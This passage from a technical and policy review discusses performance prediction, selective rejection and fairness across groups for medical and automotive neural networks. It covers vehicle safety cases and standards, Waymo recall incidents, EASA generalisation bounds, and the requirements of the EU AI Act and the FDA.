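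Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found both effects in real data. They tested networks on five datasets in which an incidental feature correlates with the correct answer. Average accuracy rose on all five as the networks rejected more cases. When the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy fell for the worst-off group. On a language task, rejecting half of the cases raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

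One of the datasets shows how this could harm patients. The task was to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a tube, so networks can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one. Those patients may not have been diagnosed yet, so they need the network most. As the network rejected more X-rays, its accuracy for this group sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

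Jones and colleagues had more success when they first trained the networks to perform about equally well across groups. Rejecting doubtful cases then improved accuracy for every group. But the training required a group label for each example, and a developer needs results for each group to know whether it worked.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their method of rejecting images with rejecting those that had the lowest confidence scores, using a measure that also penalised the loss of correct answers. Rejecting by confidence did worse than keeping every answer in all 15 combinations of network and new domain. Other software for detecting unfamiliar patients has a similar weakness. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, warn that if it does not generalise well, it will fail for exactly the patients it should protect. They recommend against relying on it alone when the result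 affects an individual patient.

Even when rejection works as intended, it disadvantages the people whose cases are rejected. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine this disadvantage under British law, using loans and predictions of reoffending as examples. Lenders often have less complete data on applicants from groups that suffered discrimination in the past, so a model is more often uncertain about them. If the lender withholds uncertain predictions from its staff, these applicants wait longer and depend more on the judgement of an individual loan officer. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this can be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though the lender uses the same threshold for everyone.

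They consider it legally safer to show the staff every prediction and add a warning to the uncertain ones. It is unclear whether this leads to better decisions, because people often follow a model's recommendation even when it is wrong. A warning is also of little use in a car that has to brake within a second. The usual alternative is for the car to slow down whenever its detector is unsure, but a car that slows down too often is impractical.

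Small groups have a further disadvantage, because a model trained on few examples of a group will make less certain predictions about its members. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes making decisions about these people that are consistent with the larger groups they also belong to. The model would then abstain only where the evidence rules out every fair answer. This would spare small groups many rejections, but it could repeat the original error if the small group differs from the larger ones.

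A network that can reject cases still needs a performance forecast. A clinic can count the rejected cases in each patient group without diagnosing anyone, but it needs diagnoses to find out how often the accepted answers are wrong.

### The argument applied to fairness

The same four premises apply to fairness, with performance gaps between groups in place of error rates. These gaps change between domains even when the network stays the same, so earlier tests do not establish how large they are in a new domain. They are also harder to measure than average performance because each group needs its own sample, which makes prediction more necessary than in the safety argument. But predictions are less accurate for small groups, and most methods cannot predict performance by group without records of group membership.

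O'Brien argues that fairness is tied to safety when a network controls a physical system, because unequal performance puts some groups in more physical danger than others. The example in the thesis is pedestrians with darker skin, who O'Brien says are more likely to go undetected and be hit. Later tests found stronger evidence of this problem for children than for people with darker skin, but the argument is sound for any group that a detector misses more often.

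O'Brien and colleagues do not address fairness directly, but they believe their embedding map could identify images of under-represented people that fall outside the tested boxes. Developers could then label those images and use them to improve the network.

They did not test this belief. It would be true only if the under-represented images differed from the tested ones in at least one of the few numbers that define a box. Suppose that a box contains 1,000 test images, of which 980 show lighter skin and 20 show darker skin. If the network fails on 5% of the first group and 25% of the second, its failure rate for the box is

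(49 + 5) ÷ 1,000 = 5.4%.

At a clinic where half of the images in this box show darker skin, the true failure rate would be 15%. The method would still predict 5.4%, and it would count none of these images as unknown because the data used to build the map included 20 images of darker skin. Those 20 images were too few to affect the prediction.

The melanoma data included each patient's age and sex, so O'Brien and colleagues could have compared predicted and actual failure rates for men and women, or for older and younger patients. This simple experiment would have shown whether the method can predict a gap between groups at all, though not whether it works for skin tone.

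### What a predicted gap requires of a developer

A predicted performance gap between groups may come from having too little data about one of them, since cautious methods count untested conditions as failures. The developer should therefore first check the gap using labelled cases from that group.

If the gap is real, levelling down would close it without helping anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise fairness methods that do this and propose requiring a minimum rate of performance for each group instead. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) similarly considers a limit on the harm that any group may suffer. It suggests setting this limit the way hospitals and developers already agree on acceptable overall performance, such as the recall of a test for early cancer.

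When a network performs below the minimum for a group, the developer may be tempted to withhold the service from that group. Vandersluis and Savulescu defend this in some cases. In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (2024), they compare three choices: delaying release until the network works well for everyone, releasing it to everyone at once, or releasing it only to the groups for which it works well.

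Vandersluis and Savulescu's clearest example is a model from the University of Cambridge that helps women with breast cancer compare treatments. Its developers used data from almost a million women and left men out. Breast cancer is about 100 times as common in women, and it differs biologically between the sexes, so a model based on the few male cases could have given men harmful advice. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that withholding the model from women until it worked for men would have denied many women a benefit without making any man better off.

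They find melanoma a harder case. In the United States, about 30 light-skinned patients develop it for every dark-skinned patient, which partly explains the shortage of images of it on dark skin. Past discrimination and poor access to care may have made the shortage worse. Their example is DermAssist, a skin app that Google released in Europe in 2021. The model behind it was trained on 16,530 cases, of which 46 showed the darkest of the six skin types, and checked on another 4,146, of which only one did. One case is too few to estimate an error rate for that group. Google said that it collected more data before the launch, but there is no public information on how well the app works in practice.

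Vandersluis and Savulescu conclude that if such an app did more harm than good to dark-skinned patients, the developer could temporarily offer it only to light-skinned patients. They say the developer must explain the exclusion publicly and urgently collect the missing data, and the excluded patients must have easier access to doctors. Goetz and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with this one, likewise say that a clinician should see excluded patients so that their care is just as good.

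Excluding a group from using a classifier protects its members only if they would otherwise receive better care, which cannot be determined from the accuracy gap between groups alone. Suppose doctors find 70% of melanomas in both light-skinned and dark-skinned patients, and a classifier with the same false alarm rate finds 85% in light-skinned patients and 75% in dark-skinned patients. Despite the ten-point gap, withholding the classifier from dark-skinned patients would lower the share of their melanomas found from 75% to 70%. If the classifier found only 60% of their melanomas, using it in place of a doctor would harm them. Vandersluis and Savulescu agree that an app that raises many false alarms for dark-skinned users might still benefit them overall, in which case they say the developer should offer it to everyone and publish its accuracy for each group.

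Other researchers reject excluding patients with dark skin. *Bias in medical AI* acknowledges that melanoma is rarer and looks different on dark skin, but says that this "should not justify the exclusion" of these patients from the benefits of AI. *New Primary and Secondary Prevention Measures for Cutaneous Melanoma*, a systematic review from October 2026, says that developers must correct the shortage of images of darker skin before anyone uses these tools in clinics, which would delay their use for everyone, including the patients they could already help.

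Vandersluis and Savulescu reply to the argument for delay with the philosopher Derek Parfit's principle that benefits to worse-off people count for more, but not infinitely more. A large enough benefit to light-skinned patients can therefore justify releasing the app to them first. Vandersluis and Savulescu admit that nobody has shown that DermAssist provides so large a benefit.

Vandersluis and Savulescu also recognise that if companies are allowed to sell a version that works only for the majority, they have less reason to pay for one that works for everyone. They want regulators to check that each exclusion has a scientific reason and that the developer keeps to its plan for ending it. Without such checks, a temporary exclusion could easily become permanent, because a clinic that does not use the app on dark-skinned patients will not collect the results needed to improve it.

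Excluding a group because of a prediction made without labels would add to this danger. The predicted performance may be low only because the test included so few members of the group, and excluding them would keep their numbers low in the next test too. Silent running avoids this because a clinic can record the network's answers for excluded patients and compare them with the doctors' diagnoses without using the answers in anyone's care.

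Exclusion also requires a reliable way to tell who belongs to the group. Vandersluis and Savulescu say that where this is impossible, the developer should delay release until the network works reasonably well for the people it would otherwise harm. Pedestrian detection is such a case, because a car cannot keep children off the street. If a detector misses too many children, the carmaker has to improve it, lower the car's speed or keep the car away from places where children are common. These measures all affect everyone who uses the car.

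### Two decisions

For the melanoma classifier that depended on saturation, a forecast should change the decision about release. A developer might have released it because of its test score, but the ranking of context features, which required no labels from another hospital, gave good reason to hold it back and collect more varied images. The ranking could not have predicted how far the classifier's AUC would fall on SIIM-ISIC, but the developer would not have needed that number to make the decision.

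A prediction would make no difference if the invented pedestrian detector, with its limit of 10%, went to a city where 22% of encounters happen at night. The context method predicts a miss rate of

0.78 × 5% + 0.22 × 25% = 3.9% + 5.5% = 9.4%.

The predicted rate is just within the limit, but an error of one percentage point would put it outside. The developer has to collect labels with or without a prediction. Even 400 labels would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the true rate is 9.4%, it would take about 9,000 independent encounters to show that the detector meets the limit.

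## Standards and safety cases for road vehicles and aircraft

A carmaker with a predicted miss rate of 9.4% and a limit of 10% has to justify its decision to release the detector or hold it back. Developers of cars and aircraft increasingly justify such decisions with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and a performance prediction can be part of the evidence. The main standards and regulations require evidence that the system is safe in the conditions its developer declares, but they mostly let the developer choose that evidence. None of them requires a prediction made without labels from the new domain.

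Four voluntary documents shape these arguments for road vehicles. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI components. Most of the software checks in ISO 26262 do not work on neural networks. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component.

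### From the operating domain to a threshold

The context method predicts that the invented pedestrian detector will miss 17% of people in the city with more night encounters, which is over the limit of 10%. Suppose the carmaker responds by declaring an ODD that covers the city's streets only in daylight, which lowers the predicted miss rate to 5%.

The car must then be able to tell when it is leaving the ODD. Tunnels are dark at noon, and a trip that begins in daylight may end after sunset. If 2% of encounters still happen in the dark, where the detector misses 25% of people, the predicted rate is

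0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 25% = 4.9% + 0.5% = 5.4%.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For this detector, a person on a dark street is a known hazardous scenario. If a camera update darkened daytime images and caused the detector to miss more people, and nobody had thought of this, it would be an unknown hazardous scenario. The developer has to reduce the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable.

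The standard traces such hazards to two kinds of weakness. The specification may be incomplete, for example because nobody considered people in wheelchairs, or the system's performance may be insufficient, as when a network cannot detect a person against a dark background. The weakness leads to dangerous behaviour when a triggering condition occurs, such as an unlit street.

The context method is useful mainly for known scenarios. Methods that use unlabelled images, such as the embedding map of O'Brien and colleagues, may help find unknown scenarios by picking out unfamiliar images for people to examine.

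The limit of 10% has to come from an analysis of the whole car. ISO/PAS 8800 includes guidance on metrics and thresholds for AI components, but it leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level work described in other standards. According to its introduction, AI has too many applications and is changing too fast for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk, so the document concentrates on principles for an argument specific to each project. ISO abandoned a proposed second part on general requirements in March 2026, according to its record for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026).

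The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, originally gave 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. This criterion applies to the whole vehicle, so a carmaker that adopted it would still have to convert it into a limit on how often the vehicle fails to detect pedestrians.

### The evidence for release

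AMLAS divides the work on a machine-learning component into six stages: defining its role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage the developer produces evidence and a written argument that the evidence is good enough. The data must be relevant to the intended use, complete, accurate and balanced. Verification uses data that the developer did not use to train the model.

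AMLAS therefore relies on labelled test results. A prediction from unlabelled images could not replace them, but it could help show whether the test data still resembles the environment where people will use the system.

In the safety case for the daytime detector, the main argument might consist of four statements:

- Claim: in daylight in the new city, the detector misses at most 10% of people.
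- Evidence: in the old test, it missed 40 of 800 people by day, or 5%.
- Assumption: the daytime miss rate is about the same in the new city.
- Evidence for the assumption: when the carmaker ran the detector silently in the city, it missed 24 of 400 people by day, or 6%, with a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points.

The last statement is needed because the argument would otherwise depend on the assumption that failed for O'Brien and colleagues on German street images. It lets the labelled sample support the claim directly, so the claim no longer needs the prediction. The prediction was still useful earlier, when the carmaker decided to exclude night-time conditions. Writing the assumption down also gives a reviewer something specific to challenge.

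UL 4600 requires an independent assessment of the safety case but sets no miss rate that every vehicle must achieve. Developers can include a performance prediction in the safety case if they can defend it. An assessor should check how far the method's earlier predictions were from the observed results, especially when the city or camera changed.

### Comparing the prediction with results in use

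After release, the developer can check the prediction using the safety performance indicators described in UL 4600. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and the developer ties it to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

Suppose people label 2,000 daytime encounters from the first months of use and find that the detector missed 160 (8%, with a margin of error of 1.2 points). The detector still meets its 10% limit. But the assumption that the old daytime rate of 5% would carry over was wrong, and the carmaker should not rely on that assumption for the next city. An indicator tied only to the 10% limit would not have revealed the error.

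The threshold trades missed warnings against false alarms. If the carmaker labels 400 encounters a month and investigates whenever the miss rate exceeds 7%, a true rate of 5% will cause a false alarm in about 3% of months, and a true rate of 8% will trigger an investigation in about 75% of months.

The detector's output does not show which people it missed, so reviewers have to check a random sample of recordings, or the carmaker has to compare the camera with another sensor, though that sensor may miss some of the same people. ISO/PAS 8800 includes guidance on collecting data in the field, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and retraining and re-approving an AI component.

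### Waymo's freeway construction zones

In 2026, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives a chronology of the safety recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles and consisted of a software update.

On 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones a total of six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a lane closure and into lanes with active construction. They failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.

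The filing does not describe Waymo's testing before April, but the measures Waymo took after Phoenix were evidently not enough for the Bay Area. A developer who treated "freeway construction zone" as a single context would have grouped a closed ramp in Phoenix with a row of cones in California. The failure rate for that context could change with the type of closure, just as the hypothetical detector's rate at night changed with the street lighting.

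Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway operations on 25 June. This return depended on a prediction that the updated cars would handle construction zones they had not yet encountered. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after further incidents in construction zones, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States and issued another recall for closed lanes, for which it was still developing a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

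NHTSA is similarly investigating whether a 2025 software update stopped Waymo's robotaxis from running school bus stop signs, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo installed it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

In another of the year's failures, on 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might be unable to cross, slowed down and kept going. Predicting a detector's miss rate would not have prevented this failure, because the car detected the water but responded wrongly.

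Waymo narrowed its cars' approved operating conditions the same day, using weather controls and changes to its maps. In May, flash floods in Atlanta trapped some of its cars anyway. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026) that the flooding had begun before the official advisory, one of the signals it uses to monitor the weather. Excluding floods from an ODD protects passengers only if the company or the car can detect a flood in time.

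The freeway filing lists 13 events but not how many construction zones the cars passed. Thirteen failures would be a rate of 1.3% in 1,000 zones but 0.013% in 100,000. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) argues that companies should have to report the miles their automated systems drive, because crash counts alone cannot show how safe a system is. Regulators also need that information to compare a predicted failure rate with the observed one.

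### What regulators require before a system enters a new area

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One version is a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea; the other is a Global Technical Regulation, a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and China (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

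The binding version, UN Regulation No. 185, will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the text on 30 July 2026, which gave them six months to do so.

Both versions require the manufacturer to make a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, the manufacturer must describe the ODD, including its geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users. Sidley also notes that the draft template contained no quantitative performance requirements. One provision states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision," but specifies no rate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group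 told the UN forum that the rules rely less on strict pass-fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in use.

These rules allow a performance prediction in the safety case. The approval authority decides whether it is convincing, and may ask for more tests. Consumer Reports supports much of the draft but objects that "competent and careful" is too vague unless regulators specify how to measure it. This vagueness also affects predictions, because no one can tell whether a predicted miss rate of 5% is good or bad until someone has established what a careful driver would miss.

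Guidance on interpreting the rules was still being prepared in 2026. In April, WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, proposed changing a passage on safety cases that referred to "no new behaviours or traffic flows." The change would add traffic density and types of moving road user, and would mention traffic behaviour separately because the definition of an ODD does not include it (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). Traffic behaviour matters when a driving system is moved to another city, because pedestrians there may cross between moving cars much more often even if the roads, speed limits and weather are the same.

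Approval under the UN rules does not by itself allow driverless vehicles onto public roads. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that individual countries issue those approvals, and they control new areas in different ways:

- Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires the responsible authority in each state to approve the area where a driverless vehicle will operate.
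- Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for authorisations that specify the locations and circumstances in which a vehicle may drive itself. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, sets out draft safety principles for deciding whether to authorise one.
- The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for automated driving, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. States can add their own conditions. California issues permits for a stated ODD, and a company needs approval to extend its permit to a new area.
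- China published a mandatory standard in July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs gives its starting dates as July 2027 for new vehicle types and July 2028 for all types.

The American system leaves the most to the developer. Consumer Reports warns that without independent review, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which only the manufacturer decides whether a vehicle is safe enough. NHTSA is considering guidance on automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases, validation and driving in work zones (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

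### Generalisation bounds in aviation

Aviation regulators have gone further in specifying what a developer must show about the network itself. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that distinguishes the operating conditions of the whole system from the ODD of the component that contains the network. For a camera system that helps a pilot find the runway, the system's conditions might include daytime approaches in clear weather, which the component's ODD would translate into ranges for input properties such as image brightness and the angle of the runway. The developer must show that the training and test data cover those ranges.

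EASA's guidance also calls for a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how far the network's true error rate is likely to be from its measured one. It has the form

P(|true error rate − measured error rate| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ε is the largest difference allowed and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For a finished network and n independent test examples that nobody used to train or select it, one standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

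ε = √(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, ε is 1.4 percentage points. A developer would need about 18 billion examples to bring ε down to 10⁻⁵. If a test has no failures, only about 300,000 examples are needed to support an upper limit of 10⁻⁵ on the error rate. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it has to hold for any error rate. Bounds calculated from the training data have to allow for all the networks that training could have produced, and for large networks they are often too loose to be useful.

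A generalisation bound is a performance prediction, but not one for a changed domain. It assumes that the test examples come from the same mix of conditions as the flights. Suppose that a runway detector fails on 1% of approaches in full daylight and 10% at dusk, and that 5% of the test approaches were at dusk. Its error rate in the test is about 1.5%. At an airport where 30% of approaches are at dusk, it would be

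0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 10% = 3.7%,

which is outside the 1.4-point bound, although every approach is within the ODD. Covering the ODD is therefore not enough. The developer also has to match the frequencies of different conditions or reweight the test results, as the context method does.

In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications that build on its guidance. Industry is writing a more detailed standard for developing airborne machine-learning systems (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the United States). The committee responsible formed in 2019 and had aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page for the committee's European half, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate paper on reinforcement learning, the method O'Brien used to train the robot arm, has a target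 date of June 2027.

### Differences in risk between road users

These documents address fairness much less than safety. Because the UN template sets no quantitative performance requirements, it sets no limit on the gap between a detector's miss rates for children and adults. ISO/PAS 8800 mentions ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report on bias in AI systems, only as an example of additional guidance. AMLAS requires balanced data, and checking for balance will reveal a shortage of children in the test set if the developer has recorded people's ages.

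German law forbids driverless cars from weighing people's lives by their personal characteristics when an accident is unavoidable. This rule governs choices between people the car has already detected, so a car could comply with it and still put children at greater risk than adults if its detector misses children more often.

The draft British principles come closest to a fairness requirement. Under them, automated vehicles should improve road safety "for all" and interact safely with all road users, particularly vulnerable ones, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The Highway Code, which the vehicles would have to follow, lists children, older adults and disabled people among those who need particular care. Neither principle sets a numerical requirement or mentions skin tone.

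Automated cars could improve road safety in total without improving it for each group, so it matters greatly which of these "for all" means. Suppose that human drivers injure 80 adult and 20 child pedestrians a year in a city, and that automated cars replacing them would injure 40 adults and 25 children. Total injuries would fall by 35%, from 100 to 65, but injuries to children would rise by 25%.

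The same problem could go unnoticed in the safety case for the daytime detector. If 40 of the 400 people in the silent test were children and the detector missed eight of them, it would have missed 20% of the children, but the claim that it misses at most 10% of people would still be true.

ISO 21448 has a rule against unreasonable risk to specific road users, so the carmaker would have to investigate once it had seen these figures. It would not have the figures, or this reason to investigate, if it had not recorded people's ages.

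## Rules for medical devices, biometrics and other high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closer than the vehicle standards to requiring separate results for different groups of people. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and some uses of face recognition. These duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a clinic. The Act doesn't require anyone to predict performance without labels, but such predictions could help answer questions that arise under several of its articles.

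### Accuracy that "can be expected"

The European Commission's *Article 13*, the amended text of the Act, requires providers to give deployers instructions for use. The instructions must include the level of accuracy for which the system has been "tested and validated and which can be expected." They must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy and, "when appropriate," the system's performance for specific groups of people.

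Under this wording, the tested level and the expected level are the same number, although they can differ widely, as they did for O'Brien's melanoma classifier. A provider who reported only its test result would not be telling a new clinic what level to expect. The provider could address the difference under the duty to describe circumstances, for instance by warning that accuracy falls on smartphone photographs. If the provider has measured the fall, the context method can predict the accuracy for a clinic where most photographs come from phones.

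The words "when appropriate" leave the provider some discretion over reporting results by group, and the Act sets no maximum gap between groups.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy and robustness. The Act sets no numerical minimum for either, so the provider has to choose a level and justify it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

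*Article 10*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider's data practices to cover how it collected the data and where they came from. The training and test data must be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where it will be used. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could endanger people's health or lead to discrimination.

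Images from the same kind of setting can still differ in ways that affect a network's performance. HAM10000 and the Barcelona images both came from dermatology practice, but the networks that Pınar and colleagues tested did much worse on the Barcelona images. A provider with unlabelled images from the planned clinics could use an embedding map to look for kinds of image that its test set lacks, then collect labels for those.

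Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. As with vehicles, comparing those data with a recorded prediction could show that one of the provider's assumptions was wrong.

### Dates and products

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. In July, a few days before that date, an amending law took effect, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It postponed them because the supporting standards and the national authorities were late. The position is now as follows:

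| System | Where the AI requirements come from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems on the Act's list, such as remote face identification | The AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that an outside body has to assess | The AI Act and medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Machinery law, to which the Commission must add matching requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Vehicle and aviation law | When those laws adopt matching requirements |

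Cars and aircraft were already mostly outside the Act's direct reach. A carmaker therefore has no direct duty under Article 13 to report how often its detector misses children. Under the amending law, legislation for cars and aircraft will "in due course" include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, including those on data, instructions and accuracy. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* reports that three parliamentary committees have backed common minimum requirements for automated driving and mutual recognition of national authorisations. The full Parliament expected to vote on this negotiating position in December 2026.

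The amending law moved machinery into the same category as cars. A warehouse cart that uses a neural network as a safety component would now come under machinery law. If the network only plans the route and its failure could not endanger anyone, it would probably not be a safety component under the Act's amended definition.

Medical devices stayed under the Act, which Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) calls unfortunate for manufacturers. That may change, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for these devices, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to back removing requirements that appear in both laws and to ask the Commission for rules tailored to AI devices,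 according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. Parliament planned a full vote for the session of 14 to 17 December, to be followed by negotiations with the member states. Separately, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product laws already protect people as well as the Act does, so that it can limit duplicate duties.

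Systems already on the market get a further exemption. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules will cover them only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A company that first sells a skin-lesion classifier in 2027 and never alters it could therefore sell the same model in 2029 to a clinic whose cameras and patients are unlike any in its test, without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. The exemption depends on whether the network has changed, but an unchanged network's error rate can still change with new cameras and patients. Medical device law would still apply, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

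### The missing standards

Companies usually show that they comply with EU product law by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked for standards on accuracy, robustness, data quality and several other subjects.

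The first harmonised standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, was announced on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers quality management, which Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies as the subject of Article 17. Following the standard would not necessarily teach a company how to measure a model's performance, such as the sensitivity of a melanoma classifier.

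The standards on measurement are less advanced. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists drafts on risk management and on ways to evaluate the accuracy of computer vision systems. *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), the entry by the Serbian standards institute (ISS) for a draft on accuracy and robustness, lists 6 January 2026 as the closing date for public comment. The new legal dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply even if these standards are not ready. They could settle whether a provider may base its expected accuracy on a prediction, and how it would have to check the prediction first.

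### Permission to use sensitive data

A provider needs to know people's ethnicity to compare error rates by ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnicity as a special category of data, along with health and some biometric data. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the Act's original exception, which allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. It is already in force, so companies can start checking for bias before the high-risk rules apply.

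According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, the organisation must show that it could not correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must also restrict access to the data it uses, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Two of these conditions make it harder to check a network in new places. A clinic that records its patients' ethnicity under this rule cannot pass the records to the provider, although it could probably count the missed melanomas in each group and send only the totals. A provider that has corrected a bias must delete the data that revealed it, so it may be unable to repeat the comparison on the network's next version. This matters most for small groups, whose data take longest to collect.

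The amending law states that the permission in Article 4a does not oblige deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. Age and sex are not special categories of personal data, so a developer can compare a detector's miss rates for children and adults without relying on Article 4a, though ordinary data protection rules still apply.

### What the FDA asks of American medical devices

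In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies can sell them. Its guidance recommends what to include in an application but does not bind manufacturers.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the whole life of a device. The agency asks for test data that represent the intended patients, and for results by subgroup as well as overall. It also recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance after release, because patients, equipment and clinical practice change. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how companies and hospitals measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect declines.

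The FDA issued its final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review before it makes a significant change to a device. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, along with how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review. These changes may include local adaptations that differ between hospitals.

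For a skin-lesion classifier, the plan might allow retraining on images from a new camera if the new version finds at least 85% of melanomas in a fresh labelled test and does no worse than the old version in any skin-tone group. The manufacturer could use label-free performance prediction to identify the hospitals where the classifier needs retraining. The prediction would be weak evidence that the retraining had worked, because retraining can change the relation between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

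In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor despite limited evidence about some patient groups. The handheld device shines light on a lesion and uses an algorithm to help primary care doctors decide whether to refer the patient. In the main study, at 22 centres, it flagged 95.5% of 224 skin cancers but cleared only 20.7% of benign lesions. Few of the melanomas in the company's studies came from groups in which the disease is rare, so the FDA required further testing after release in patients who represent the US population. It chose to allow the device for everyone and measure any gap in performance later, rather than delay authorisation or exclude the groups with little data. This choice is easier to defend for a device with a low threshold for referral than for one that clears most lesions.

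The FDA also supported O'Brien's work on performance prediction, and its own scientists have studied a related problem. *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models* (Burgon et al., 2024) describes a tool that blends three test images in varying proportions and records how a network classifies the blends. Burgon and colleagues tried it on networks that classified chest X-rays, for example by whether the patient had COVID-19. Each network assigned a disproportionate share of the blends to one class, although this was not apparent from its performance on the real test images. When tested on patients from a group missing from their training data, the networks tended to assign too many of them to that same class.

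A developer can therefore use the tool to see which kind of error to expect in an unfamiliar group. It does not give an error rate, and the blends contain only what was already in the test images, so they could not simulate images from a new scanner.

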